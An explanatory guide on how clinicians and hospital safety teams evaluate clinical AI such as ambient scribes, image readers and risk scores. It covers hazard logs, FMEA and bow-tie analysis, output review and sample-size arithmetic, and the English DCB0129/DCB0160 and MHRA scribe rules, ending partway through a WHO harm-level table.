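# How clinicians and safety teams evaluate the safety and robustness of clinical AI

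## What safety means for AI used in patient care

Clinical AI is machine-learning software that hospitals and clinics use in caring for patients. It learns patterns from large numbers of past examples, such as labelled X-rays or old medical records, instead of following rules a programmer wrote. These tools now read scans, predict which patients will get worse, draft clinical notes and suggest treatments. They all make mistakes, so evaluating their safety means finding out how a mistake could reach a patient, how often that happens, and whether the people using the tool catch mistakes in time. Most of this work requires clinical knowledge more than computing skill, so doctors, nurses, pharmacists and hospital safety teams can do much of it themselves.

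### Kinds of clinical AI

An image reader analyses a scan or a photograph. A typical one marks a possible abnormality on a chest X-ray for the radiologist to check. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, calls this assistive AI. The FDA's *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* places autonomous AI at the opposite end of the spectrum from assistive AI. An example of autonomous AI is a product that identifies normal X-rays and writes the reports without a radiologist.

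A risk score turns the data in a patient's record into a number or an alert. The Epic Sepsis Model, for example, monitors hospital patients for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. More than half of US hospitals deployed it. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospital patients.

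An ambient scribe, usually called ambient voice technology in the UK, listens to a consultation and soon afterwards produces a draft clinical note for the doctor to check and sign. *Patient Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (IHI Lucian Leape Institute, 2024) pointed out that many scribes drop small talk by design, and that scribes at the time could not recognise body language. If a patient winced while saying "I'm fine", the note would record the patient as fine and omit the wince.

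Decision support is any tool that gives a clinician advice, an alert or a risk score and leaves the decision to the clinician. This includes most image readers, as well as tools that use a large language model (LLM), an AI system that produces text in response to text, like the models behind chatbots. At 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, staff could press a button in the patient's record, and the software sent the de-identified notes to an LLM and displayed its comments on diagnosis, tests and treatment. The clinician could ignore the comments.

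### Hazards, incidents and harm

*Towards an International Classification for Patient Safety* (Runciman, Hibbert and colleagues, 2009) defined 48 patient safety terms for a World Health Organization project. The important ones apply to AI with little change.

If an ambient scribe sometimes leaves drug allergies out of the note, that tendency is a hazard, meaning a situation that could lead to patient harm, whether or not it has done so yet. When the scribe omits a particular patient's penicillin allergy, the omission is an incident, an event that harmed a patient or could have done so. If the doctor notices the omission before signing the note, the incident is a near miss, meaning that somebody caught it before it harmed the patient. If nobody notices, a colleague prescribes amoxicillin, which is a penicillin, and the patient happens not to react, it is a no-harm incident. If the patient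 does react, the result is harm, which for Runciman and colleagues includes suffering and disability as well as injury and death.

Definitions of a near miss vary. Runciman and colleagues use the term only for incidents that never reached the patient. *Classification of patient-safety incidents in primary care* has a category for incidents in which a timely intervention prevented harm, which would include a nurse stopping a wrong infusion a minute after it started. The wider definition suits clinical AI better because evaluators want to know who or what stopped the error and how close it came to harming the patient.

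The dropped allergy is also an error of omission, because the tool left out something the note needed. An error of commission is something wrong or unsafe that the tool adds, such as a drug the patient never mentioned. Omissions are usually harder to find because nothing on the page looks odd.

### Why an accurate tool can still be unsafe

Research on decision support mostly measures accuracy, the share of outputs that are correct, or a similar metric. Accuracy gives every error the same weight and does not measure what happens after the system produces an output. Whether a patient is harmed depends on how serious the error is, whether someone catches it, and what the clinician does next.

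An AI tool can be highly accurate and still be unsafe. In an invented example, two tools read the same 1,000 chest X-rays from an emergency department, 100 of which show a collapsed lung. Both tools read 950 correctly, so both are 95% accurate.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct readings | 950 | 950 |
| False alarms | 40 | 10 |
| Collapsed lungs the tool misses | 10 | 40 |
| Patients sent home untreated if staff catch half the misses | 5 | 20 |
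| Patients sent home untreated if staff catch 1 miss in 10 | 9 | 36 |
| Patients sent home untreated if staff catch 9 misses in 10 | 1 | 4 |

A false alarm means the radiologist has to look again and the patient may get an unnecessary scan, but a missed collapsed lung can be fatal. If staff are equally watchful with both tools, tool B therefore leaves four times as many patients in danger as tool A.

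Accuracy is a crude measure, so evaluators should always ask for sensitivity too, which is the share of sick patients the tool finds. Tool A has a sensitivity of 90% and Tool B 60%, so for every 100 patients with a collapsed lung, Tool A misses 10 and Tool B misses 40. How many of those patients go home untreated also depends on the staff, and the more sensitive tool can still leave more patients untreated. If a department using Tool B catches nine in ten of its misses, four patients go home untreated. If a department using Tool A has stopped looking closely at films the tool did not flag, and catches only one of the 10 misses, nine go home untreated.

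Karraz and Shahin (2026) argue in *MDEF-AI* that two systems with identical technical performance may produce entirely different outcomes, depending on how clinicians interact with them. Their main concern is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when one's own judgement or the evidence should have overruled it. They also suggest that clinicians may be reassured when a tool raises no alert. If a doctor then missed a diagnosis, the incident record would show the doctor's error but not the AI's part in it. The paper is conceptual and has no new data, so the effect of this false reassurance is a hypothesis, though a plausible one, and it is what goes wrong in the careless department above.

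Real evaluations also show that correct advice can be unsafe. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Kenyan tool's advice matched local guidelines in 99% of encounters but was potentially harmful in 7.8%. Hospitals cannot assume that a human check will catch the harmful advice. The IHI Lucian Leape Institute panel called that check a surprisingly weak layer of protection, because people are poor at staying vigilant when their part in a process is passive.

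### Robustness and drift

A tool that was safe in testing may become unsafe when its patients, inputs, users or settings change. Robustness is how well it keeps working safely despite such changes. Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, reviewed 274 studies and found that researchers used the word in eight different ways. Four concerned how a model handles altered inputs such as blurred images, missing data, new patients or care settings, and attacks using deliberately manipulated inputs. The other four concerned how developers build a model: wrong labels in the training examples, too few examples of a rare outcome, an unstable choice of which measurements to use, and the design and training of the model itself. A vendor who calls a product "robust" should therefore expect to be asked what it is robust to.

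Drift is a change in a tool's performance over time because patients, data, practice or the software have changed. The FDA glossary defines only data drift, where the inputs change, such as when a hospital starts to see a different mix of patients. A tool's advice can also go out of date while its inputs and software stay the same, if new research shows that an old treatment is a bad idea.

### What an evaluator can do without the code

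Someone with no machine-learning training can evaluate a clinical AI tool without seeing the model's code or training data. They need the tool's outputs, patient records to compare them with, access to some of the tool's users, and enough clinical judgement to tell a trivial error from a dangerous one. For example, a pharmacist can test how a risk-scoring tool handles missing data by removing the potassium result from a test record and checking whether the tool flags the gap or gives a score without a warning. A hospital can check how a tool performs in a new setting by running it on its own patients.

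This approach cannot find the cause of a failure inside the model. Suppose an image-reading tool misses fractures in children more often than in adults. Clinicians can measure the difference and judge how much it matters, but they cannot tell whether the developers trained the model on too few children or whether the software shrinks the images until small bones blur. Finding and fixing the fault is the job of the vendor or the hospital's technical staff, who may use explainability methods, which try to show why a system produced a particular output. The hospital can stop using the tool on children immediately, before anyone has found the cause.

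### Two pieces of arithmetic

Almost every evaluation looks at a sample and tries to say something about all the patients outside it. A 95% confidence interval expresses how far chance alone could have thrown the result off. Say reviewers check 200 scribe notes and find a serious error in 10 of them, a rate of 5%. For a rate *p* in a sample of *n* cases, the simplest formula for the interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

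which here gives 5% plus or minus 3 points, or 2% to 8%. (Statistical software uses better formulas for small counts and would put it at roughly 2.5% to 9%.) If the team repeated the exercise many times with fresh samples, about 95 in every 100 such intervals would contain the true rate. Checking 2,000 notes and finding 100 errors would narrow the interval to between 4% and 6%. Ten times the work makes the answer only about three times as precise.

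The interval accounts only for chance. If the reviewers missed half the errors, or if the 200 notes came from easy appointments, the interval will be just as narrow but the estimate will be wrong.

The simple formula doesn't work when the reviewers find no errors. It gives 0% plus or minus 0, which would mean that 200 clean notes prove the scribe never makes errors. Reviewers can instead use the rule of three: if no event is found in *n* cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. This is because, if the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent cases are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is close to 3/*n*, so any rate much higher than 3/*n* would very probably have produced at least one event.

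Finding no serious errors in 300 notes is still compatible with a serious error in up to 1% of notes. A hospital group that produces 50,000 notes a year could therefore have as many as 500 such errors a year. To lower the limit to 1 in 1,000, reviewers would need to find no serious errors in about 3,000 notes. Finding no errors in a very small sample shows very little. Agweyu and colleagues had 14 patients aged 60 or over, and the tool's advice matched local guidelines for all 14. They reported an interval of 77% to 100% for this result, so the true rate of advice that departs from the guidelines could be as high as 23%. The rule of three gives a similar limit of 21%.

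### How much testing stands behind tools on the market

Most clinical AI tools reach the ward before regulators and manufacturers have settled these questions, at least in public. Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for registered clinical trials of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025 and found them for 34 devices, or 2.5%. Twelve had posted results, and three had measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the 34 with trials. Most of these products reach the US market through the 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one but does not require a new trial.

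The paper's title makes a stronger claim than its method supports. The team found trials by following registry links in the FDA's summaries and did not search systematically for unregistered studies, so the count probably misses some testing. The abstract also overstates the number of prospective trials (those planned before the data came in). It describes all 34 as prospective, but the paper's table classes four as retrospective. Still, even if ten times as many devices had patient outcome data, they would make up only about 2% of the total.

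The count also leaves out generative AI tools, which are now spreading fastest through clinics. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* counts 1,614 devices on the FDA list by September 2026, none of which uses generative AI or an LLM. A hospital that buys an LLM-based scribe or advice tool therefore doesn't even have an FDA clearance to rely on.

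Plenty of guidance has been published on how to evaluate clinical AI, but little of it is for hospitals. *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI* (López Medina, 2026) collected 46 frameworks and classed 88% of those it could assess as aimed at research. Four were explicitly about usefulness in the clinic, and none met the review's full criteria for validation. The review also scored the frameworks against ten ethical principles from UNESCO, and human oversight scored lowest, at 24.4%. That is a share of the possible points, not of the frameworks. Each framework could earn two points for addressing a principle directly or one for doing so indirectly, and the published percentages fit a maximum of 90 points, of which human oversight earned 22. Between 11 and 22 frameworks therefore mention it at all. The review included papers such as a simulation study of sample sizes and an overview of AI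 in dentistry, which will have lowered the scores, but the result for human oversight is still poor given that most clinical AI depends on it as a safeguard.

A hospital's own staff can fill much of this gap with the following methods, listed in the order a team would normally use them.

| Method | The question it answers |
|---|---|
| Listing hazards | How could this tool harm a patient here? |
| Output review: clinicians score a sample of outputs against written criteria | How often is the tool wrong, and how badly? |
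| Checking agreement between reviewers | Would other reviewers have given the same scores? |
| Difficult and misleading test cases | What makes the tool fail? |
| Simulation with clinicians | What do users do when the tool is wrong? |
| Silent trial: the tool runs on current patients while the staff treating them cannot see its outputs | Does it work on this hospital's patients? |
| Staged introduction to live care | What changes once staff act on the outputs? |
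| Monitoring | Is the tool still as safe as it was at the start? |
| Incident reporting and investigation | What part did the tool play when something went wrong, and what has to change? |

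## Listing how the tool could harm a patient

Before testing a tool, the team lists the ways it could harm a patient in the setting where staff will use it. Later tests are based on this list, so a missing hazard may go unnoticed until it causes an incident. The team should include people who work in the clinic every day, such as a doctor, a nurse and a pharmacist, as well as someone who knows the software.

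### From intended use to hazard log

The team begins with an intended-use statement, a short description of the patients the tool is for, the people who will use it and the decisions it affects. For an ambient scribe in adult outpatient clinics, it might read: "The tool drafts a summary of the consultation for the doctor or specialist nurse to correct and sign. Other staff will rely on the note when they prescribe. The tool is not for children or for consultations through an interpreter." The vendor will have its own statement, and any difference between the two needs extra testing. The team should also write down which functions the clinic won't use. NHS England warns in its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* that users can instruct a scribe to do things outside its intended purpose, such as giving feedback on a clinician's performance.

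Next, someone maps the workflow by watching real clinics from start to finish. The official procedure might require doctors to read each note as soon as the patient leaves, but the observer might find them signing eight notes together at lunchtime. In *The medical algorithmic audit*, Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) advise mapping what happens before and after the tool runs, including the safeguards that already catch errors. In an outpatient clinic, one safeguard might be a pharmacist who asks about allergies before handing over the medicine.

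At each step on the map, the team asks what could go wrong. The tool could leave something out, add something false, produce its output too late, or stop working. Its output could also end up in the wrong patient's record.

The team then scores each hazard for severity and likelihood, often from 1 to 5, and multiplies the two scores. Likelihood here means how often a patient would be harmed, which is usually far less often than the tool makes the error. A risk matrix is a grid with severity along one side and likelihood along the other, usually coloured to show which combinations need attention first.

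The best controls remove the hazard by design, and the next best add a barrier against it. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, tells manufacturers in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) to try both before they consider warnings, which it calls the lowest level of risk reduction. For example, if doctors copy each note from the scribe into the patient's record, they could paste it into the wrong one. Connecting the scribe directly to the record removes the pasting. If the only control is a poster telling staff to be careful, doctors could still paste a note into the wrong record.

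Finally, the team enters each hazard in a table called a hazard log, along with its cause, possible harm, scores and control. Each entry also lists an owner, who has to keep the control working, and the remaining risk, which somebody senior has to accept. The team reopens the log whenever the vendor updates the software, the clinic changes how it works or an incident reveals something new.

### Failure mode analysis and bow-tie analysis

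Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) comes from engineering. The team goes through the workflow map one step at a time and lists the ways each step could fail, along with the effects of each failure. Part of an FMEA for a scribe might look like this:

| Step | Failure | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor starts the recording | Starts it after the patient has begun talking | The note lacks the first symptom the patient mentioned |
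| Software turns speech into text | Mishears a dose because it copes badly with the patient's accent | The letter to the GP gives the wrong dose |
| LLM writes the summary | Turns "if this were diabetes" into a diagnosis of diabetes | Other doctors treat the patient as diabetic |
| LLM writes the summary | Leaves out a drug allergy | A colleague prescribes the drug |
| Doctor pastes the note into the record | Opens the wrong patient's record | Two patients have incorrect records |

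Many teams add a third score, for how hard the failure would be to catch in time, and multiply all three to get a risk priority number. If the missing allergy scores 5 for severity, 3 for likelihood and 4 for difficulty of detection, its risk priority number is 60. Pasting into the wrong record might score 4, 2 and 2, which gives 16, so the team would deal with the missing allergy first.

A bow-tie analysis examines a single event in more detail. The team writes the event in the middle of a page, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, and marks the barriers along the lines connecting them. For the missing allergy, the event is a record that omits an allergy the patient mentioned. The causes include a badly placed microphone and an LLM that dropped the sentence. The consequences range from no reaction to a fatal one. The barriers on the right might be an allergy alert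 in the prescribing software and the pharmacist's question.

Drawing the barriers can show that one depends on another. The prescribing software bases its alerts on the allergy field in the patient's record. If the clinic lets the scribe fill in that field, the alert will fail for the patients whose allergies the scribe missed. The pharmacist's question still works because it doesn't depend on the record.

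FMEA suits a new tool whose hazards the team doesn't yet know, because it covers the whole workflow. But it examines failures one at a time, so it can miss combinations, such as the scribe and the alert failing together. A bow-tie diagram would show these combinations, but drawing one for every hazard would take too long. A sensible team does the FMEA first, then draws bow-ties for the few hazards that could kill or permanently injure someone.

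### A worked example: the missing allergy

A hypothetical hospital trust produces 100,000 scribe notes a year. In 2,000 of those consultations, the patient mentions a drug allergy that isn't in the record yet. The team guesses that the scribe will leave out 5% of these allergies, or 100 a year. It also guesses that a colleague will later prescribe the drug, or a closely related one, to one in ten of those patients, and that one in ten of the patients who take it will have a serious reaction. With no controls, the trust would expect about one serious reaction a year.

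For severity, the trust uses a scale from 1 (no treatment needed) to 5 (could be fatal). Its likelihood scale goes up roughly tenfold at each step:

| Likelihood score | How often a patient comes to harm |
|---|---|
| 1 | Less than once in 30 years |
| 2 | Once in 3 to 30 years |
| 3 | Between once in 3 years and 3 times a year |
| 4 | 3 to 30 times a year |
| 5 | More than 30 times a year |

The team decides that doctors must ask every patient about allergies and fill in the allergy field themselves before they can sign the note. It assumes that this will catch 95% of the allergies the scribe leaves out. Five a year would still be missed, which works out to one serious reaction every 20 years.

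| Hazard log entry | Before controls | After controls |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Record lacks a drug allergy the patient mentioned | Same |
| Cause | Microphone misses it or LLM drops it | Same |
| Possible harm | Severe allergic reaction, possibly fatal | Same |
| Control | None | Doctor asks about allergies and fills in the field before signing; prescribing software checks the field |
| Expected serious reactions | 1 a year | 1 in 20 years |
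| Severity | 5 | 5 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 2 |
| Score | 15 | 10 |
| Owner | None | Lead pharmacist for outpatients |
| Remaining risk | Not accepted | Doctors may enter "no known allergies" without asking; medical director accepts this subject to a monthly audit |

Severity stays at 5 because the control makes reactions less frequent but doesn't make them milder. The control also creates a new hazard, since a doctor in a hurry may enter "no known allergies" to get past the screen. This is worse than a blank field, because the next prescriber will think somebody asked the patient about allergies.

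It would have been easier to write "the clinician will check the note" in the control column. But if doctors noticed half the missing allergies, the trust would still expect a serious reaction every two years, so the likelihood would stay at 3 and the score at 15. To match the compulsory field, doctors would have to notice 95 of every 100 missing allergies while checking from memory, perhaps after seeing several other patients.

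The trust can test this control before relying on it. Suppose it removes the allergy from 20 notes of simulated consultations, asks the doctors who took part to check and sign them, and finds that they notice 12 of the omissions. That is a detection rate of 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 39% to 81%, which is well below 95% even at the upper end. Doctors should still read their notes because they will catch other errors, but the trust should record the check in the log as no more effective than it was in the test.

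### Objections to risk scores

Almost every number in the example is a guess. If the scribe left out 20% of new allergies instead of 5%, the trust would expect four serious reactions a year before controls, and the score would be 20. Another team might well have guessed 20%, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that FMEA has reproducibility problems. The guesses are defensible mainly because the team has written them down, so other people can challenge them and the team can replace them with rates measured in output review. They also show that the omission rate is the most urgent thing to measure, because a small sample of notes could quickly prove the 5% guess wrong.

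Multiplying the scores is harder to defend, because they are ranks, not amounts. The compulsory allergy field cut expected reactions by 95%, but the score fell by only a third, from 15 to 10. Liu and colleagues say that the risk priority number is not a measure of safety and that nobody should set a pass mark for it. They recommend it only for ranking hazards, but even the ranking can mislead. A hazard that could kill a patient less than once in 30 years scores 5 (5 × 1), the same as a trivial problem that happens every week (1 × 5). The log should therefore also give the expected number of harmed patients, and the team should discuss every hazard with a severity of 5, whatever its total score.

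A team also can't score a hazard it hasn't thought of. It can learn about hazards from other hospitals' incidents and from national bodies such as the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which has investigated ambient voice technology. But some hazards will be found only when somebody examines the tool's actual errors.

### The medical algorithmic audit

Liu and colleagues designed the medical algorithmic audit to combine an FMEA with that kind of testing. They divide it into scoping, mapping, collecting documents and data, testing, and reflection. Developers and clinicians can both carry it out, ideally together. In response to the findings, developers can retrain the model or change its alert threshold, while clinicians can add human checks, stop using the tool for some patients or withdraw it altogether.

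Clinicians first check that the vendor's intended use matches their own, and define the benefit they want and the outcomes they could never accept. They then map the care pathway and identify patient groups or unusual inputs that might cause problems. During testing, they review each false alarm and missed case to look for patterns in the errors. They also compare error rates between patient groups and, if possible, give the tool altered inputs to see how it responds. Liu and colleagues think that running new cases through the tool and seeing its outputs provides most of the benefit of access to the model's code.

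One example is an audit of a tool that looks for hip fractures on X-rays. The auditor scored each failure's severity and occurrence from 1 to 4. An occurrence score of 4 meant several times a day, and 1 meant at most once in six months. The auditor didn't score detection because staff would have struggled to notice most of the failures, so nearly all of them would have scored the same.

The tool's overall error rate was 2.5%, but the auditor found that hips with abnormal bones or joints were unusually common among the errors. Some of these patients had Paget's disease, which deforms bone. The existing data did not mark such cases, so the auditor had all the abnormal hips labelled and found that the tool's error rate on them was 50%. One suggested remedy was to stop using the tool on deformed hips if further monitoring confirmed the problem, but this would work only if staff could recognise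 these patients before the tool analysed their X-rays.

The hip fracture example is a single audit by one of the paper's authors, and it doesn't show that hospitals which audit their tools harm fewer patients. Liu and colleagues also concede that standard medical courses don't teach the necessary mix of clinical and computing skills.

### The English clinical safety standards

In England, two national standards for health software each require a hazard log and a clinical safety case, which is the body of evidence that the product is acceptably safe. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the hospitals, GP practices and other organisations that use their products. A report summarises the safety case and sets out the argument for the product's safety. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues explain in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* that a manufacturer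 can use one safety case for all its customers, but each organisation has to assess its own deployment.

Both standards also require a Clinical Safety Officer, a clinician with current professional registration and training in digital safety. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, the officer may run hazard workshops, judge the evidence that the controls work, and write or review the hazard log and safety case. The officer isn't personally accountable for the product's safety, and that responsibility stays with the organisation's top management, as the consultancy Safehand points out in *The Clinical Safety Officer*.

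A hospital has the right to see the manufacturer's safety case report, and Shahidipour (2026), in *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971*, advises always asking for it. The report should list any transferred controls, which are precautions the manufacturer expects the hospital to take. If a scribe's report transfers "the user will review every note" to the hospital, the hospital has taken on the weak control from the allergy example and should test it. Shahidipour also notes that the DCB standards exclude some products, such as standalone software that counts as a medical device and isn't part of a wider health IT system.

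The current versions of both standards date from 2018, and NHS England is reviewing them. Its public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to its *Review of digital clinical safety standards*. The present legal duty is only to "have regard to" the standards, although people often describe them as mandatory. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that recent laws allow a stricter "must comply" duty, which can extend to IT suppliers. Future versions of the standards will probably use it. All the focus groups in that review wanted to keep the requirements mandatory, and all found important gaps, including in the governance of AI.

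Many organisations don't follow the existing versions. Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025, and the replies covered 14,747 deployments of digital tools, not only AI. Among deployments with compliance data, 17.3% had both safety case reports and 70.1% had neither. These figures are rough because some organisations evidently don't know what software they have. For example, three trusts said they used only three digital tools in total. Without the reports, a hospital can't show that anyone properly looked for hazards, though the tool may still be safe.

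Having the paperwork is also weak evidence that the controls work. *My submission to the national review of clinical risk management standards* (Flashman, 2026) supports the standards but argues that organisations have reduced them to documents for getting a purchase approved. Flashman, who works for the charity Patient Safety Learning, wants safety officers to have more time, authority and protection. A hospital can check for this problem by picking one control from its log and asking the person responsible to show that it works.

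### Scribes that are not medical devices

For many ambient scribes, the hospital's own hazard work now matters more, because device law doesn't cover them. The MHRA guidance, published on 29 July 2026, sets out which scribes count as medical devices in Great Britain. A scribe is not a device if its maker intends it only to transcribe or summarise consultations, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review. The same applies to a scribe that sorts what the patient said into a medication list for the clinician to confirm. A scribe that orders tests by itself or suggests diagnoses is a device.

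A manufacturer's claims can determine whether a tool counts as a medical device. In one of the MHRA's examples, a scribe that only summarises counts as a device because its manufacturer advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objects that regulators could treat similar products differently because of how companies market them, and this example supports the objection. The MHRA does at least say that a disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" won't exempt a product from regulation if its manufacturer makes medical claims elsewhere.

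The guidance reverses an earlier position. In June 2025 NHS England said that any scribe that summarises consultations needed at least Class I device status, according to SSLMCs, which represents GPs in Surrey and Sussex. Class I is the lowest risk class, and manufacturers can declare it themselves without outside certification, so hospitals have lost less independent checking than it might seem. The bigger loss is in monitoring and reporting after the sale. Device manufacturers must monitor their products in use and report serious incidents to the MHRA, but makers of non-device scribes don't have those duties under device law.

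In all the MHRA's examples of non-device scribes, a clinician reviews, corrects or confirms the output. Critics quoted in BMJ Group's *AI scribes* say this relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products without any training in how to do so. This approach also relies heavily on human checking, even though the MHRA ranks warnings low. The guidance doesn't cover how to use non-device scribes safely, and the MHRA refers hospitals in England to NHS England's advice.

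NHS England expects a hospital to appoint a Clinical Safety Officer and complete the DCB0160 documents even if the scribe isn't a medical device. A pilot of up to four months doesn't exempt the supplier from the rules. NHS England also keeps a registry of scribe suppliers, but they certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete.

The hospital can use its contract to replace some of the missing legal duties. NHS England's 2026 letter to NHS leaders, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, asks for contracts that let the hospital audit the supplier, monitor performance and manage changes in what the product does, including when the supplier updates the AI model. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare also wants contracts to set out each side's risk controls, as HTN reports in *National Commission into the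 Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. The government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations in October 2026, according to National Health Executive's *Government backs NHS AI regulations as door opens for safe testing*. Until the recommendations take effect, the hospital can write its hazard log into the contract. In the allergy example, the supplier could agree to tell the hospital before any update that changes how the scribe summarises, so the hospital can recheck the omission rate before doctors use the new version.

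## Reviewing the tool's outputs

Clinicians can score a sample of the tool's outputs to replace the guesses in the hazard log with measured error rates and to find hazards the team missed. The team can review outputs from simulated consultations before the tool goes live, or from real ones afterwards. The review takes clinicians many hours, and seemingly minor choices about how to do it can change the measured error rate several-fold.

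### What to count

The team first decides what counts as one output. For an ambient scribe this is usually a note, and for an LLM that gives advice it is an answer. For a risk score it is an alert, though the team must also check patients who had no alert. The best unit is whatever a clinician acts on as a whole. Researchers often count sentences instead, which makes the error rate look much lower.

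Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had doctors check 450 notes, almost all of them written by the LLM GPT-4 from transcripts of mock GP consultations. They found hallucinations, meaning statements the transcript didn't support, in 191 of 12,999 sentences. That is 1.47% of sentences, but 42 for every 100 notes. The omission rate was 3.45%, or 380 omitted sentences for every 100 notes. The two percentages aren't comparable because the first is a share of the sentences in the notes and the second is a share of those in the much longer transcripts.

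Other researchers split the text into facts, but the number of facts depends on the person or model doing the splitting. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) cites work in which some LLMs found up to 2.6 times as many facts per sentence as others. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* reports that published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, and the lowest figure matches Asgari and colleagues' rate per sentence. A hospital comparing two vendors' error rates should ask each vendor what it counted.

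### Drawing the sample

The main sample should be random, so that every output has the same chance of being in it. The simplest way is to export a list of last month's notes, give each one a random number in a spreadsheet, sort by that number and review from the top. Asking doctors to send in notes doesn't work, because they will send the ones they remember.

A random sample will contain very few of the cases that worry the team most. In the allergy example, patients mentioned a new drug allergy in 2,000 of 100,000 consultations, so a random sample of 457 notes would include about nine such consultations. If the scribe leaves out 5% of new allergies, the reviewers would have a 63% chance of seeing no omissions.

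The team therefore needs a second sample, taken only from consultations in which the patient mentioned an allergy. It has to find these consultations by searching the transcripts, because a search of the notes would miss the cases in which the scribe left the allergy out.

Suppose the reviewers check 60 of these consultations and find the allergy missing from 12 notes. That is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of 10% to 30%, so the team's guess of 5% was too low. With the compulsory allergy field, the trust should now expect one serious reaction every five years instead of every 20 years, but the likelihood score is still 2.

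Other high-risk samples might cover patients who take ten or more drugs, or consultations in which a relative does most of the talking. The team should report each of these separately from the random sample. If 5% of randomly sampled notes and 20% of notes from allergy consultations contain a serious error, the pooled rate will fall between the two and depend on how many of each the team reviewed.

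### How many outputs to review

For the random sample, the team can rearrange the formula for the confidence interval to find the number of outputs it needs:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

Here *p* is the error rate the team expects and *d* is the margin of error it will accept. To estimate a rate of 5% to within 2 percentage points, the calculation is

1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95/0.02² = 456.2

which rounds up to 457 outputs. A margin of 1 point would take 1,825. If the team thinks the rate might be as high as 10%, it needs 865 outputs for the 2-point margin.

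The formula assumes that the notes are independent, but one doctor's notes may share faults, perhaps because she speaks quietly or sits far from the microphone. The usual correction multiplies the required sample by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of notes per doctor and ρ measures how alike one doctor's notes are, from 0 (no more alike than notes from different doctors) to 1 (identical). If 457 notes come from ten doctors and ρ is 0.02, the multiplier is about 1.9, so the sample is equivalent to about 240 independent notes and the margin grows to nearly 3 points. With five notes from each of about 90 doctors, the multiplier would be only 1.08.

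Reviewing is slow. In a study by UMass Amherst and the company Mendel, trained clinicians took an average of 92 minutes to label one AI-generated summary, according to Clinical Trials Arena. At that speed, 457 summaries would take 700 hours. Notes of short consultations should go faster, but even at ten minutes per note, two reviewers who each reviewed every note would need a combined total of about 150 hours. A hospital that can review only 100 notes will still get a rough estimate, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points around a 5% rate.

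Software can help review outputs. Mendel's own detector tended to overestimate the number of hallucinations but also caught some that the human experts had missed. A hospital could use a detector like this to choose outputs for closer inspection, but it shouldn't rely on the detector for a final error rate without checking that rate against clinicians' reviews.

### Giving reviewers the source record

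Reviewers need to see the information the tool worked from. For a scribe, this is the recording or transcript of the consultation, and for a discharge summary, it is the patient's whole hospital record. Someone reviewing an image reader needs the image and a reliable answer to compare with the tool's, such as a later CT scan or the opinion of several specialists. Someone reviewing advice needs the clinician's notes and the local guidelines.

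Without the source, a reviewer can only judge whether the output looks plausible. If a patient said she takes 5 mg of ramipril, a blood pressure drug, and the note says 10 mg, nothing in the note will look wrong, because both are normal doses.

Reviewers find omissions more easily if they read the source and list what the output must include before opening it. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* describes a version of this method in which clinicians define a small set of key facts for each case. Checking the output against a list of key facts is quick, but it won't reveal false statements about anything not on the list, so someone still has to read the whole output.

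A fixed format helps reviewers too. For a pilot of AI discharge summaries, Stanford's hospital doctors designed a format with a one-line reason for admission, an overview of the stay and a section on each diagnosis (Stanford, 2026). The tool also linked each statement to the note it came from, according to epocrates. Such links make it much faster to check for false statements, but a missing fact has no link, so they don't help reviewers find omissions.

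The source can be incomplete. For *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 senior doctors compared both kinds of summary for 100 randomly selected hospital stays without knowing which was which. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* reports that the human-written summaries were just as likely to contain hallucinations as the model-written ones. One explanation the researchers offer is that the doctors who wrote the summaries knew things that weren't in the record. Reviewers should therefore mark a statement that contradicts the source differently from one that the source doesn't mention.

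### The scoring sheet

The sheet should score factual accuracy, errors of commission, errors of omission, severity and likelihood of harm separately, because a tool can do well on one and badly on another. *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested leading LLMs on 100 invented eye cases. The four strongest commercial models gave the right diagnosis in 90.8% of their answers, but 22.5% of the answers were potentially harmful. Every wrong diagnosis was scored as potentially harmful, so at least 13% of the answers were potentially harmful even though the diagnosis was right. Another LLM did the grading, so clinicians need to confirm the exact figures.

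Reviewers can rate severity using the five levels of harm in the World Health Organization's patient safety classification.

| WHO level | Meaning, in brief | Example of an AI error that could cause it |
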